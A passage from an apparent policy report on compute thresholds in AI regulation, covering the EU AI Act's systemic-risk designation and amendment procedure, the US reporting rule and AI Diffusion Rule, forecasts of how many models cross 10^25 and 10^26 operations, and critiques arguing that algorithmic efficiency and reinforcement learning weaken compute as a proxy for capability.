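The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk when the presumption does not cover it. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert has to name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. An alert does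 not itself classify the model. The Commission first informs the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, and then decides whether to investigate.

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. They include the model's number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, the compute used to train it, the kinds of input and output it can handle, its benchmark results and its number of users. The annex keeps the November draft's figure of 10,000 business users as a sign of wide reach. It does not weight the criteria, so a provider cannot tell from the annex whether its own model is at risk of designation.

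A provider that disagrees with the designation must wait six months after the decision before asking for a reassessment, and must give detailed new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 offers no such reassessment to a provider whose model entered the category through its compute. That provider makes its argument when it notifies the Commission. If its model later becomes ordinary, the surest way for it to leave the category is for the Commission to raise the threshold.

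### What crossing the threshold means in Europe and in America

The American threshold triggered only reporting requirements. The order did not presume that a model was dangerous because of its compute, so developers had no presumption to rebut. In the EU, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. If the model is released under an open-source licence, the provider also loses an exemption from some of the Act's paperwork.

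The invented model, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would trigger all of these duties under the EU rules but would have required no report under the US order. The EU duties took longer to take effect, starting on 2 August 2025, whereas the US order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports. The EU threshold is also narrower, covering only general-purpose models, with no lower figure for biological data and no counterpart to the US reports on computing clusters.

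The EU uses its threshold as more than the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, because the full set of duties applies as soon as a model enters the category. A mistaken classification therefore burdens a European provider much more than an unnecessary report would have burdened an American one, so the exception and the accuracy of the threshold matter more in the EU.

### How the Commission can amend the threshold

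Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend "the thresholds" and to supplement benchmarks and indicators in light of technological change, such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The plural "thresholds" is probably left over from the November draft, which contained a second number for business users. The Commission's view is that it could adjust the value, add thresholds, or do both. Delegated acts can amend only the non-essential parts of a law, so abolishing the whole category would almost certainly take new legislation.

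The clause's stated purpose is for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art", but it doesn't specify whether they should be raised or lowered. One of its examples, better algorithms, is a reason to lower the number, while the other, cheaper computation, is a reason to raise it. The purpose itself can also require an increase, because a number meant to single out the leading models has to rise if those models use ever more compute.

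The Council and Parliament disagreed over whether to use delegated acts. The presidency had proposed implementing acts, which national governments help to control through a committee, and said it preferred them because they gave member states more involvement. In its November note, it listed the compute threshold among six powers still in dispute and asked governments where they could give way. Parliament prevailed on the threshold, and a draft from after the deal, still online as Algolia's *Article 52a*, already combines 10^25 with delegated acts.

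Article 97 governs the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts whom each member state appoints. Their advice does not bind it.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Each institution has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from one of them is enough to stop the act.
4. The act enters into force if neither objects, or earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not.

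Suppose the Commission adopted an act on 1 March to raise the threshold to 10^26. The new threshold could apply within weeks if Parliament and the Council both said they would not object. Otherwise it would apply from the start of June, or from the start of September if either extended the period for objections. If either objected, the threshold would stay at 10^25. These deadlines apply only after adoption, and the Act does not limit how long the Commission may take to prepare a proposal.

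The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024 and must report on its use in late 2028, about nine months before the period ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end of the period. Either institution can also revoke it at any time. Earlier amendments would then stay in force, but any further change to the threshold would require an ordinary amendment to the Act. By contrast, the US Secretary of Commerce could change the US threshold without anyone's approval.

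### "Shall adopt" and "when necessary"

The wording can be read as requiring the Commission to update the threshold or only allowing it to. The case for a duty rests on the words "shall adopt", which negotiators used to replace "is empowered" in the November draft's provision on the compute threshold. "Is empowered" is the usual language for an option, and Article 52 uses it for the Commission's power to amend the criteria of Annex XIII. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also supports a duty because it calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time".

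The argument that the Commission has discretion over updating the threshold, not a duty to update it, rests on the words "when necessary". The Act does not specify who decides that an update is necessary, how far the threshold may differ from the state of the art, or how often the Commission must review it. The Commission also writes on its question-and-answer page that it "may update the threshold", but its reading carries limited weight because it is the institution that would be under the duty.

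The two phrases fit together best as a conditional duty. If the Commission concludes that the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, it must act. This reading gives "shall" a meaning without ignoring the condition. It also makes the duty hard to enforce, because the Commission can avoid it by not reaching a conclusion, and a court would probably hesitate to overrule it on such a technical question. The US order's "update as needed on a regular basis" had a similar weakness, although it at least called for regular attention. The EU clause has the advantage of stating a purpose against which outsiders can judge the threshold. Experts and national governments had done so by April 2026, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that they had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

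## 2024 to May 2025: Commerce's proposed reporting rule and its end

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys the industries that supply the military, was responsible for collecting the reports. It first sent AI companies a one-off survey. Later in 2024 it proposed a permanent rule with its own technical conditions, which would have replaced the order's default thresholds. President Trump revoked the order before BIS finalized the rule.

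### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent the mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. BIS regularly conducts such surveys under the Defense Production Act, so it did not have to write a new regulation first.

A survey like this misses any developer the agency doesn't know about, however large its model. The proposed rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would instead have required companies to compare their own plans with the thresholds and report any that met them. Companies that had already answered the survey would have had to report only what had changed since.

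### How BIS rewrote the technical conditions

BIS chose notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. Comments were due by October 11. The order's update clause did not require this procedure. The procedure would have slowed later changes, because once the thresholds were in the Code of Federal Regulations, revising them would normally have taken another round of proposal and comment.

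| Condition | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No condition |
| Speed of the cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
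| Capacity of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| One multiplication plus one addition | No counting rule | Two operations |

BIS kept the order's main threshold and noted that it still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The order's clause on models had left "training" undefined. BIS defined it as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, explicitly including pre-training and fine-tuning. But BIS applied the threshold to each "training run" and gave both terms the same definition, so it was unclear whether a developer had to add separate stages together. Suppose a developer pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and refined it months later with another 2 × 10^25. The developer would have to report if the two stages counted as one run, totaling 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but not if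 they counted as separate runs.

The rule that multiplication and addition count as separate operations prevented a simpler dispute over totals. AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, called a multiply-accumulate. A developer that counted each step as one operation would get half the usual total, and the formula 6ND would become 3ND. A model trained with 1.6 × 10^26 operations by the standard count would then count as only 8 × 10^25, and its developer could claim to be below the threshold.

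The order had not specified which advertised chip speed to use for clusters. BIS chose the lower one by adding the words "without sparsity". At that speed, a cluster needs about 101,000 Nvidia H100s to qualify, compared with about 50,500 at the higher speed. The proposal did not name a number format, however. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so some owners might still have been unsure which speed to use.

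The higher network speed threshold excluded some clusters. An owner of 120,000 H100s linked at 200 gigabits per second would have had to report them under the order but not under the proposal.

The proposal dropped the order's requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre. The requirement is absent from both the proposed reporting conditions and the definition of a large-scale computing cluster. Under the order, an owner with 40,000 H100s at each of three sites did not have to report them at either chip speed, even if fast links joined the sites. Under the proposal, links faster than 300 gigabits per second would have made the sites one reportable cluster. This would have removed the easiest way to avoid reporting, although an owner could still have avoided it by using slower links. BIS did not explain the change, and some doubt remains because the proposal still refers to "data center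 networking", which a lawyer could read as a network inside one building.

Moving biological models to a separate survey mainly helped small developers. A university laboratory that trained a protein model with 1.2 × 10^23 operations would not have had to send quarterly notices, and would have had to answer questions only if BIS found it and sent it the survey.

### What companies would have had to do

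The duties applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres.

A developer or cluster owner above the thresholds would have emailed BIS a notice of its plans for the next six months on the 15th of each January, April, July and October. Because the notices were due every three months and each covered six, BIS would normally have learned of a training run three to six months before it began, if the developer had planned it by then. BIS would then have sent questions about the subjects in the order, such as security measures and red-team results, and could have added others. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

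A company with no further activity to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. If it sent its last notice of activity in April 2025, its confirmations would have run from July 2025 to January 2027. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) told clients that failing to comply could lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Prison was the more serious penalty, since the fine is trivial for a company that can afford 10^26 operations.

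The proposal was less clear about clusters that already existed. The order covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, but BIS used the words "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession". Under a literal reading, an owner that had finished building its cluster before the rule took effect might never have had to report it. It was also unclear whether an owner had to keep reporting on a cluster it had already reported and still ran.

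BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources. It estimated that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report.

BIS also said three times that it expected to update the technical conditions, but gave no schedule or criteria. Only one of those statements gives any hint of whether the thresholds would rise or fall. In assessing the effect on small businesses, BIS predicted that more companies would reach the thresholds as the technology spread, and added that updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time". This suggests that officials expected to raise the thresholds. They did not discuss lowering them to keep up with better training methods.

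BIS also used the proposal to respond to the argument that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act. It pointed out that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know how many American companies could build dual-use foundation models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. If too few companies could build them, the government might take steps to stimulate development. This reasoning ties the reports to industrial supply more directly than the order did. The connection is weaker for the tests on biological weapons, which BIS justified by saying that the defence industry had to prepare for attacks by adversaries who use AI.

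### What commenters said about the thresholds

Trade associations concentrated on how to count compute and how often to report. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, noted that developers can calculate training compute in several ways. It asked BIS to follow principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had agreed on since the January survey. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) also recommended the Forum's principles and complained that the definition of a training run was unclear. Neither association objected to 10^26 or suggested another number. Both asked BIS to consult industry before revising its questionnaire, and CCIA wanted enough time for that consultation before any change to the reporting process.

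Both also considered 5,000 hours far too low, but neither gave its own estimate. They asked for reports once or twice a year, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them only once a year. Reports every six months would have given BIS advance notice of most runs, since each report would have covered the next six months. If annual reports had also covered only six months, half of each year would have been left out. A developer could have reported in January, trained a model from August to October and not reported it until the following January.

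The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, objected to compute thresholds altogether. It argued that they would cover some harmless large models and miss smaller models that perform better. It wanted performance thresholds that would change with capabilities and risks, and pointed to draft guidelines for assessing models by capability from the US AI Safety Institute, another Commerce body. The criticism of compute thresholds is fair, but a performance threshold could not have alerted BIS to models that companies had not yet trained.

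The Center also worried about open-source projects, in which it may be unclear who owns or possesses a model. That would have been a serious problem at a lower threshold, but the threshold of 10^26 operations was unlikely to affect an informal group of volunteers, because renting the chips alone to reach it costs tens of millions of dollars.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the rule. Writing for the institute in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) called it a promising first step. Chaudhry also asked that companies report unexpected dangerous capabilities within a week and that BIS keep a register of large chip clusters. For the register, Chaudhry recommended the order's definition of a cluster, which specified a single data centre and a 100-gigabit network. This would have restored coverage of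 the clusters with slower networks that BIS proposed to drop, but owners could have avoided registration by splitting their chips between sites.

Chaudhry observed that dual-use models were becoming more capable while needing less compute, and proposed that chips should eventually help verify where they are and how their owners use them. Better hardware tracking would help BIS catch developers that failed to report a large training run, but it would do little about dangerous models trained with less compute than the threshold.

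### The revocation of the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other measures. The comment period on the proposed rule had closed on October 11, 2024, but BIS had not issued a final version. The revocation ended the default thresholds and the Commerce Secretary's duty to define and update them. Commerce had proposed new technical conditions once during the order's 15 months but never put any into force.

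A proposed rule is not binding, so no company had been required to send quarterly notices under it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed the proposal as not finalised in November 2024. BIS appears never to have finalised it, but it is unclear whether the agency formally withdrew it. In a further order on January 23, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

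The revocation left some of the legal basis for the reports in place. BIS had cited Biden's order, the Defense Production Act, and an older executive order that delegates the Act's powers to Commerce. The last two were still in force, so BIS could have sent AI companies another survey, but it no longer had an instruction to do so or a threshold for deciding which companies to ask.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its moving threshold

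A week before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also used 10^26 in an export rule. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. It was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments. It took effect on January 13, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. The rule relied on export control law rather than Biden's AI order, so it stayed in force after the order was revoked.

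The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export a model's weights if the developer had not published them and training took more than 10^26 operations. BIS would normally refuse a licence for most destinations. An exception covered recipients headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, mainly close allies, if they met security requirements. The rule could therefore prevent a developer from storing its model in much of the world, whereas the 2023 order required developers that crossed its threshold to send the government information.

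BIS explained why it chose 10^26 operations, which the 2023 order had not done. It said that the weights of models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and that foreign developers offered comparable models, so controlling those weights would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available.

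The rule also contained the detailed counting method that the reporting proposal had lacked. It counted pre-training and all later training, and its worked example gives 6ND. It also covered training data generated by another model. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add that model's training compute too. Suppose a company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, kept its weights unpublished, and used its unpublished output for a fifth of the training operations of a second model, which took 5 × 10^25 operations in total. Neither model exceeds the threshold alone, but the second would count as at least 1.3 × 10^26 and need an export licence.

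The most unusual provision linked the threshold to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. BIS did not control those at all, and it reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model that was weaker than the best open one. The rule therefore exempted every closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the most advanced open model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. In effect:

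threshold = the larger of 10^26 and C

Here C is the compute needed to match the best open model. Tying the threshold to C is an early form of indexing, which lets a threshold change with a reference point without a new decision by the regulator. When BIS wrote the rule, no known open model had used more than 10^26 operations, so the threshold started at 10^26. If a developer anywhere in the world had then released an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold would have risen to that level.

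Better training methods would normally reduce C over time, but BIS specified that, "to provide certainty", C would not decrease with algorithmic improvements. If researchers had later found a way to match the same open model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have stayed at 3 × 10^26, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have remained exempt. The formula that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 would instead have lowered the threshold as models improved. The two approaches differ because an export control on a model loses its value once an equally good one is free to download, whereas a dangerous model remains dangerous, and worth reporting, however many others exist.

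The index required some judgment because developers could not look up C, which depended on a choice of benchmarks and an estimate of how efficiently someone could reproduce the open model. BIS let exporters classify their own models using its guidance or any technical opinions the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy published. Otherwise, exporters could ask BIS for a ruling.

For chips, BIS instead announced increases to its limits in advance. Approved data-centre companies from outside the group of close allies could install chips in each country up to a limit that rose from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS aimed to keep these companies roughly a year behind the largest clusters and said the timetable would give industry predictability. It set no figures beyond 2027 and planned to review the limits every year.

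On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's compliance duties began, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. In the government's spring 2025 list of planned rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) renamed the entry "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", although the description covered rescinding only portions of the rule and issuing a simpler replacement. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Freifeld (2026) reported that a former official told Reuters the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. The Diffusion Rule's text was apparently still formally in place ten months after Commerce's announcement.

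## 2024 to 2026: evidence on how quickly a fixed compute number goes out of date

Most compute thresholds, unlike the one in the Diffusion Rule, stay at the number legislators chose until someone revises them. Research from 2024 to 2026 gives a fair idea of how fast these numbers go out of date, but the evidence is mixed on whether they should then go up or down.

### Why a threshold may need to rise or fall

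Growth in training compute and falling chip costs are both reasons to raise a fixed threshold over time. Developers put more compute into their largest training runs almost every year, so more models pass the threshold, including many that are well behind the leaders, and officials have to handle reports on models that interest them less. Computing is also getting cheaper. *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November 5), by the research group Epoch AI, finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. If rental prices fell at the same rate, the cost of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimated at $70 million in 2024, would drop to about $21 million by 2027, and smaller companies would begin to reach that threshold.

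Rising algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold, because developers can eventually match the models legislators had in mind without reaching it. Suppose the threshold is set at 10^26 operations when the leading developers train with that amount, and that this is also the least compute that produces a model able to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. The largest runs then grow fivefold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third each year. Two years later, the leading runs take 2.5 × 10^27 operations, and a developer can reproduce the dangerous ability with 1.1 × 10^25. The threshold would have to rise 25-fold to cover only the leaders, but fall ninefold to cover every model with the dangerous ability. Left at 10^26, it would cover models far behind the leaders and still miss some that could help build the weapon.

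The right adjustment therefore depends on the law's purpose. The EU AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise the number as those models improve. Because the US order focused on dangerous tasks, there was more reason to lower its number, although BIS seems to have expected it to rise. A government concerned with a fixed level of danger might still leave its threshold alone if defences improve. For example, a model with the hacking ability of a 2024 model does less harm once software companies have repaired the flaws it could exploit.

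### How long a tenfold margin lasts

Legislators who want to cover only future models can set the number above all current ones, as the American drafters did. If the compute used for the largest runs grows g-fold a year, a tenfold margin lasts t years, where g^t = 10. This gives:

t = log 10 / log g

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at ten times the compute of today's leading models would be reached in about 17 months. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year.

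| Growth in the largest runs per year | Time until they grow tenfold |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |

At any growth rate in the measured range, a fixed compute threshold goes out of date in less time than legislators usually need to act. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect 20 months later. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs would have grown about 14-fold over those 20 months.

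The same formula applies to efficiency. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the example above, then after 2.1 years a developer can reproduce that ability with a tenth of the original compute.

Training compute grows in jumps, so the trend is a poor guide to when the first model will cross a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. At a steady fivefold a year from there, training compute would have reached 10^26 by about March 2024. The first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26 is xAI's Grok 3, which came out almost a year later, in February 2025. Grok 3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, 22 times as many as GPT-4, which came out 23 months earlier. That is almost exactly fivefold growth a year.

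It is less clear whether growth has continued at that pace. The largest run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was for Grok 4, xAI's next model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend had continued from Grok 3, the largest run by then would have used nearly 6 × 10^27. Either growth has slowed or developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate their largest runs. A slowdown is plausible. Longer training has accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest runs grew at that rate too, a tenfold margin would last two and a half years.

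### Forecasts of how many models will cross the line

A regulator also needs to know how many models to expect. Kumar and Manning published a forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* in April 2025. They used 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, leaving out 2024 because data for recent years is usually incomplete.

They estimate how much compute the world will spend on AI, decide what share goes to training released models, and divide that share among models of different sizes. To project growth in the total, they took a weighted average of the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute in the database and a 3.4-fold rate from a forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of compute would go to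 training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after.

To divide training compute among model sizes, Kumar and Manning assume that later years will follow nearly the same pattern as 2023. The largest model that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, took an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Models within a factor of ten of it used about 90% of all the 2023 training compute in the database, and models in the next tenfold band below used about 9%.

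The simulation also requires an assumption about how much of the budget the largest run takes. If it takes half, at most two developers can do a run of that size, but if it takes 5%, up to 20 can. The researchers let this share vary between roughly 5% and 50%, and ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| End of year | Total above 10^25: median (90% range) | Total above 10^26: median (90% range) | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run: median (90% range) |
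|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above each fixed compute threshold grows by more every year. In the median forecast, 32 models pass 10^25 FLOP during 2026 and 48 during 2028. Kumar and Manning warn that this could overload regulators and burden a growing number of developers. They suggest that governments could hire more staff and reduce the requirements for less risky models, or exclude some models altogether.

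The last column describes a threshold that moves with the largest run. For instance, a regulator could identify the largest existing model every three months and require reports on any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. The number of new models covered each year then stays close to 15. If the threshold is about a third of the largest run's compute (half an order of magnitude below it), the number stays at six to eight. This would help an agency with a fixed staff and suit a law about the leading models, but not a law about a fixed level of danger. With the largest run at 5 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would need no report, although it could do as much harm as GPT-4 could in 2023.

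Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting model by using it to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. They regard this as considerable evidence that the forecasts will hold. The evidence is weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data that included those years, and because the ranges were wide. For 2021, the median estimate was nine AI models within a factor of ten of the largest, with a range of 5 to 34, and the actual number was 19.

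The forecast counts models whether or not they carry legal duties. It includes Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe or America, and video generators that may not count as general-purpose AI. It leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and may acquire duties of their own. The database also lacks many less prominent models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high, especially for thresholds far below the largest training runs.

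A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimated how many notable models would appear each year and how close they would come to the largest in compute. Its median forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030, the median was 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The two forecasts draw on the same database, so they are only partly independent.

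### What Epoch AI has counted so far

Nobody appears to have published a full count for late 2026. The most detailed count available, from Epoch AI, lists 33 models with at least 10^25 operations, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 that the group believes are below that threshold but cannot rule out. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives a count of "over 30" models at or above the threshold as of June 2025 and reports that developers announced about two a month during 2024. If that pace had continued, the total would be about 70 by December 2026, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 77.

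Secondary reports from spring 2026 give different counts of models, 12 in one and more than 30 in another. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that writes for compliance teams, attributed the higher figure to an Epoch AI update that May. The figure matches Epoch AI's own count, but that count was already a year old. The lower figure may be a count of companies, since 12 developers made the 33 models on the list. The website is not a reliable guide to the data, since it also reported that training compute had grown 44-fold a year since 2023, nearly nine times the rate Epoch AI gives. The 44 may be a slip for 4.4, Epoch AI's annual figure for notable models since 2010.

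The total is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so an error within the European Commission's 30% margin could mean they fall below the threshold.

There is even less public evidence for 10^26. A July 2026 law firm note, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, puts the number at "only a handful" but cites no source. If that is roughly right, the forecasts of 24 to 30 by the end of the year were too high. Both were based on the assumption that developers would keep putting their growing compute budgets into ever larger training runs, as they had in the past.

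### Sara Hooker's critique and the replies to it

In July 2024, before any known model had passed 10^26, the computer scientist Sara Hooker published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. At the time, she led the research laboratory of Cohere, a language model developer. She concluded that the thresholds, as governments were using them, were shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk.

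Hooker's main evidence was that smaller models kept overtaking larger ones. Falcon-180B, with 180 billion parameters, soon fell behind much smaller models such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The gap in training compute was smaller than the gap in parameters, because Meta trained its model on far more text. Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 operations, about five times the 7.2 × 10^23 that Epoch AI gives for the Llama 3 model. A fivefold saving within a year is still large when the EU and US thresholds are only tenfold apart. Hooker added that better data, further training and extra computation when the model is used can all improve a model while adding little to its training compute, and that scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than its abilities.

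Heim and Koessler had already answered part of this two months earlier, when they argued for using compute as a first filter. In their view, a threshold can capture some harmless models without having failed. Dangerous models that fall below it are a more serious problem. One answer is that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, because a developer using the same methods with more compute will usually get a better result. By the time smaller models catch up, the government will already have had warning from the threshold.

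Hooker recommended keeping compute thresholds but having them adjust automatically, for example to cover a certain top percentage of each year's models, and combining them with other measures of risk. Kumar and Manning's results support the automatic adjustment, because a relative threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. However, a threshold that rises with the largest training runs moves further above the small, efficient models that worried Hooker, so officials could identify those models only through the other measures.

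The claim that new abilities appear first in the largest models has become harder to defend since 2024. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI's methods were not as good as its rivals'.

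Stronger evidence came from Anthropic on December 4, 2026. Co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, some far less, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These included models that advanced the state of the art. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected it to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs grow little. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss highly capable models. Anthropic had supported that figure as a starting point for regulation, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

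McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, although the disclosure also advertises Anthropic's efficiency, and a firm of its size can bear the cost of reporting more easily than a smaller rival. If the figures are accurate, Hooker was right about the American number. Officials in 2023 expected the next generation of leading models to exceed it, but three years later some of the best models were still below it.

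### How developers now spend their compute

When governments chose their thresholds, pre-training accounted for nearly all of a model's training compute and most of its ability. Developers have since found several other ways to use compute to make models more capable, and each weakens the connection between training compute and ability.

One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published figures that separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of pre-training. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed pre-training loss as an industry-wide speed limit. The table shows the values for OpenAI's models given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability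 scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had by far the best pre-training but scored below both o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. A limit on pre-training loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A threshold that counted only pre-training compute would have a similar flaw, since more compute lowers loss. Kaplan found the same pattern in three Anthropic models. Their loss hardly changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, while the score rose from 130 to 140.

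Across the field, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

Counting reinforcement learning towards the total, as the EU does, solves part of the problem. But it treats every operation alike, and an operation of reinforcement learning may add more ability than one of pre-training. Outsiders cannot tell how much more, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of o1 or o3 and Epoch AI considers its usual estimation methods unsuitable for them. It is also unclear which operations belong in the count. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on it. If the developer discards three-quarters of the model's attempts and trains on the rest, generation takes about 8N operations for every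 6N of training. A developer that counted only the training would report less than half of the total.

Synthetic data and distillation let one model benefit from the compute spent on another. Synthetic data is training data produced by a model, and distillation means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose the invented 400-billion-parameter model from the first section generates 2 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations. Training a 40-billion-parameter student on those tokens and 8 trillion others takes another 2.4 × 10^24. Even if the law counts the compute used to generate the data, the student's total is 4.0 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. Including the teacher's own training would raise the total to 4.2 × 10^25. But counting all of that training would be excessive for a student that learned only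 a little from its teacher, and one teacher may be used to train hundreds of students.

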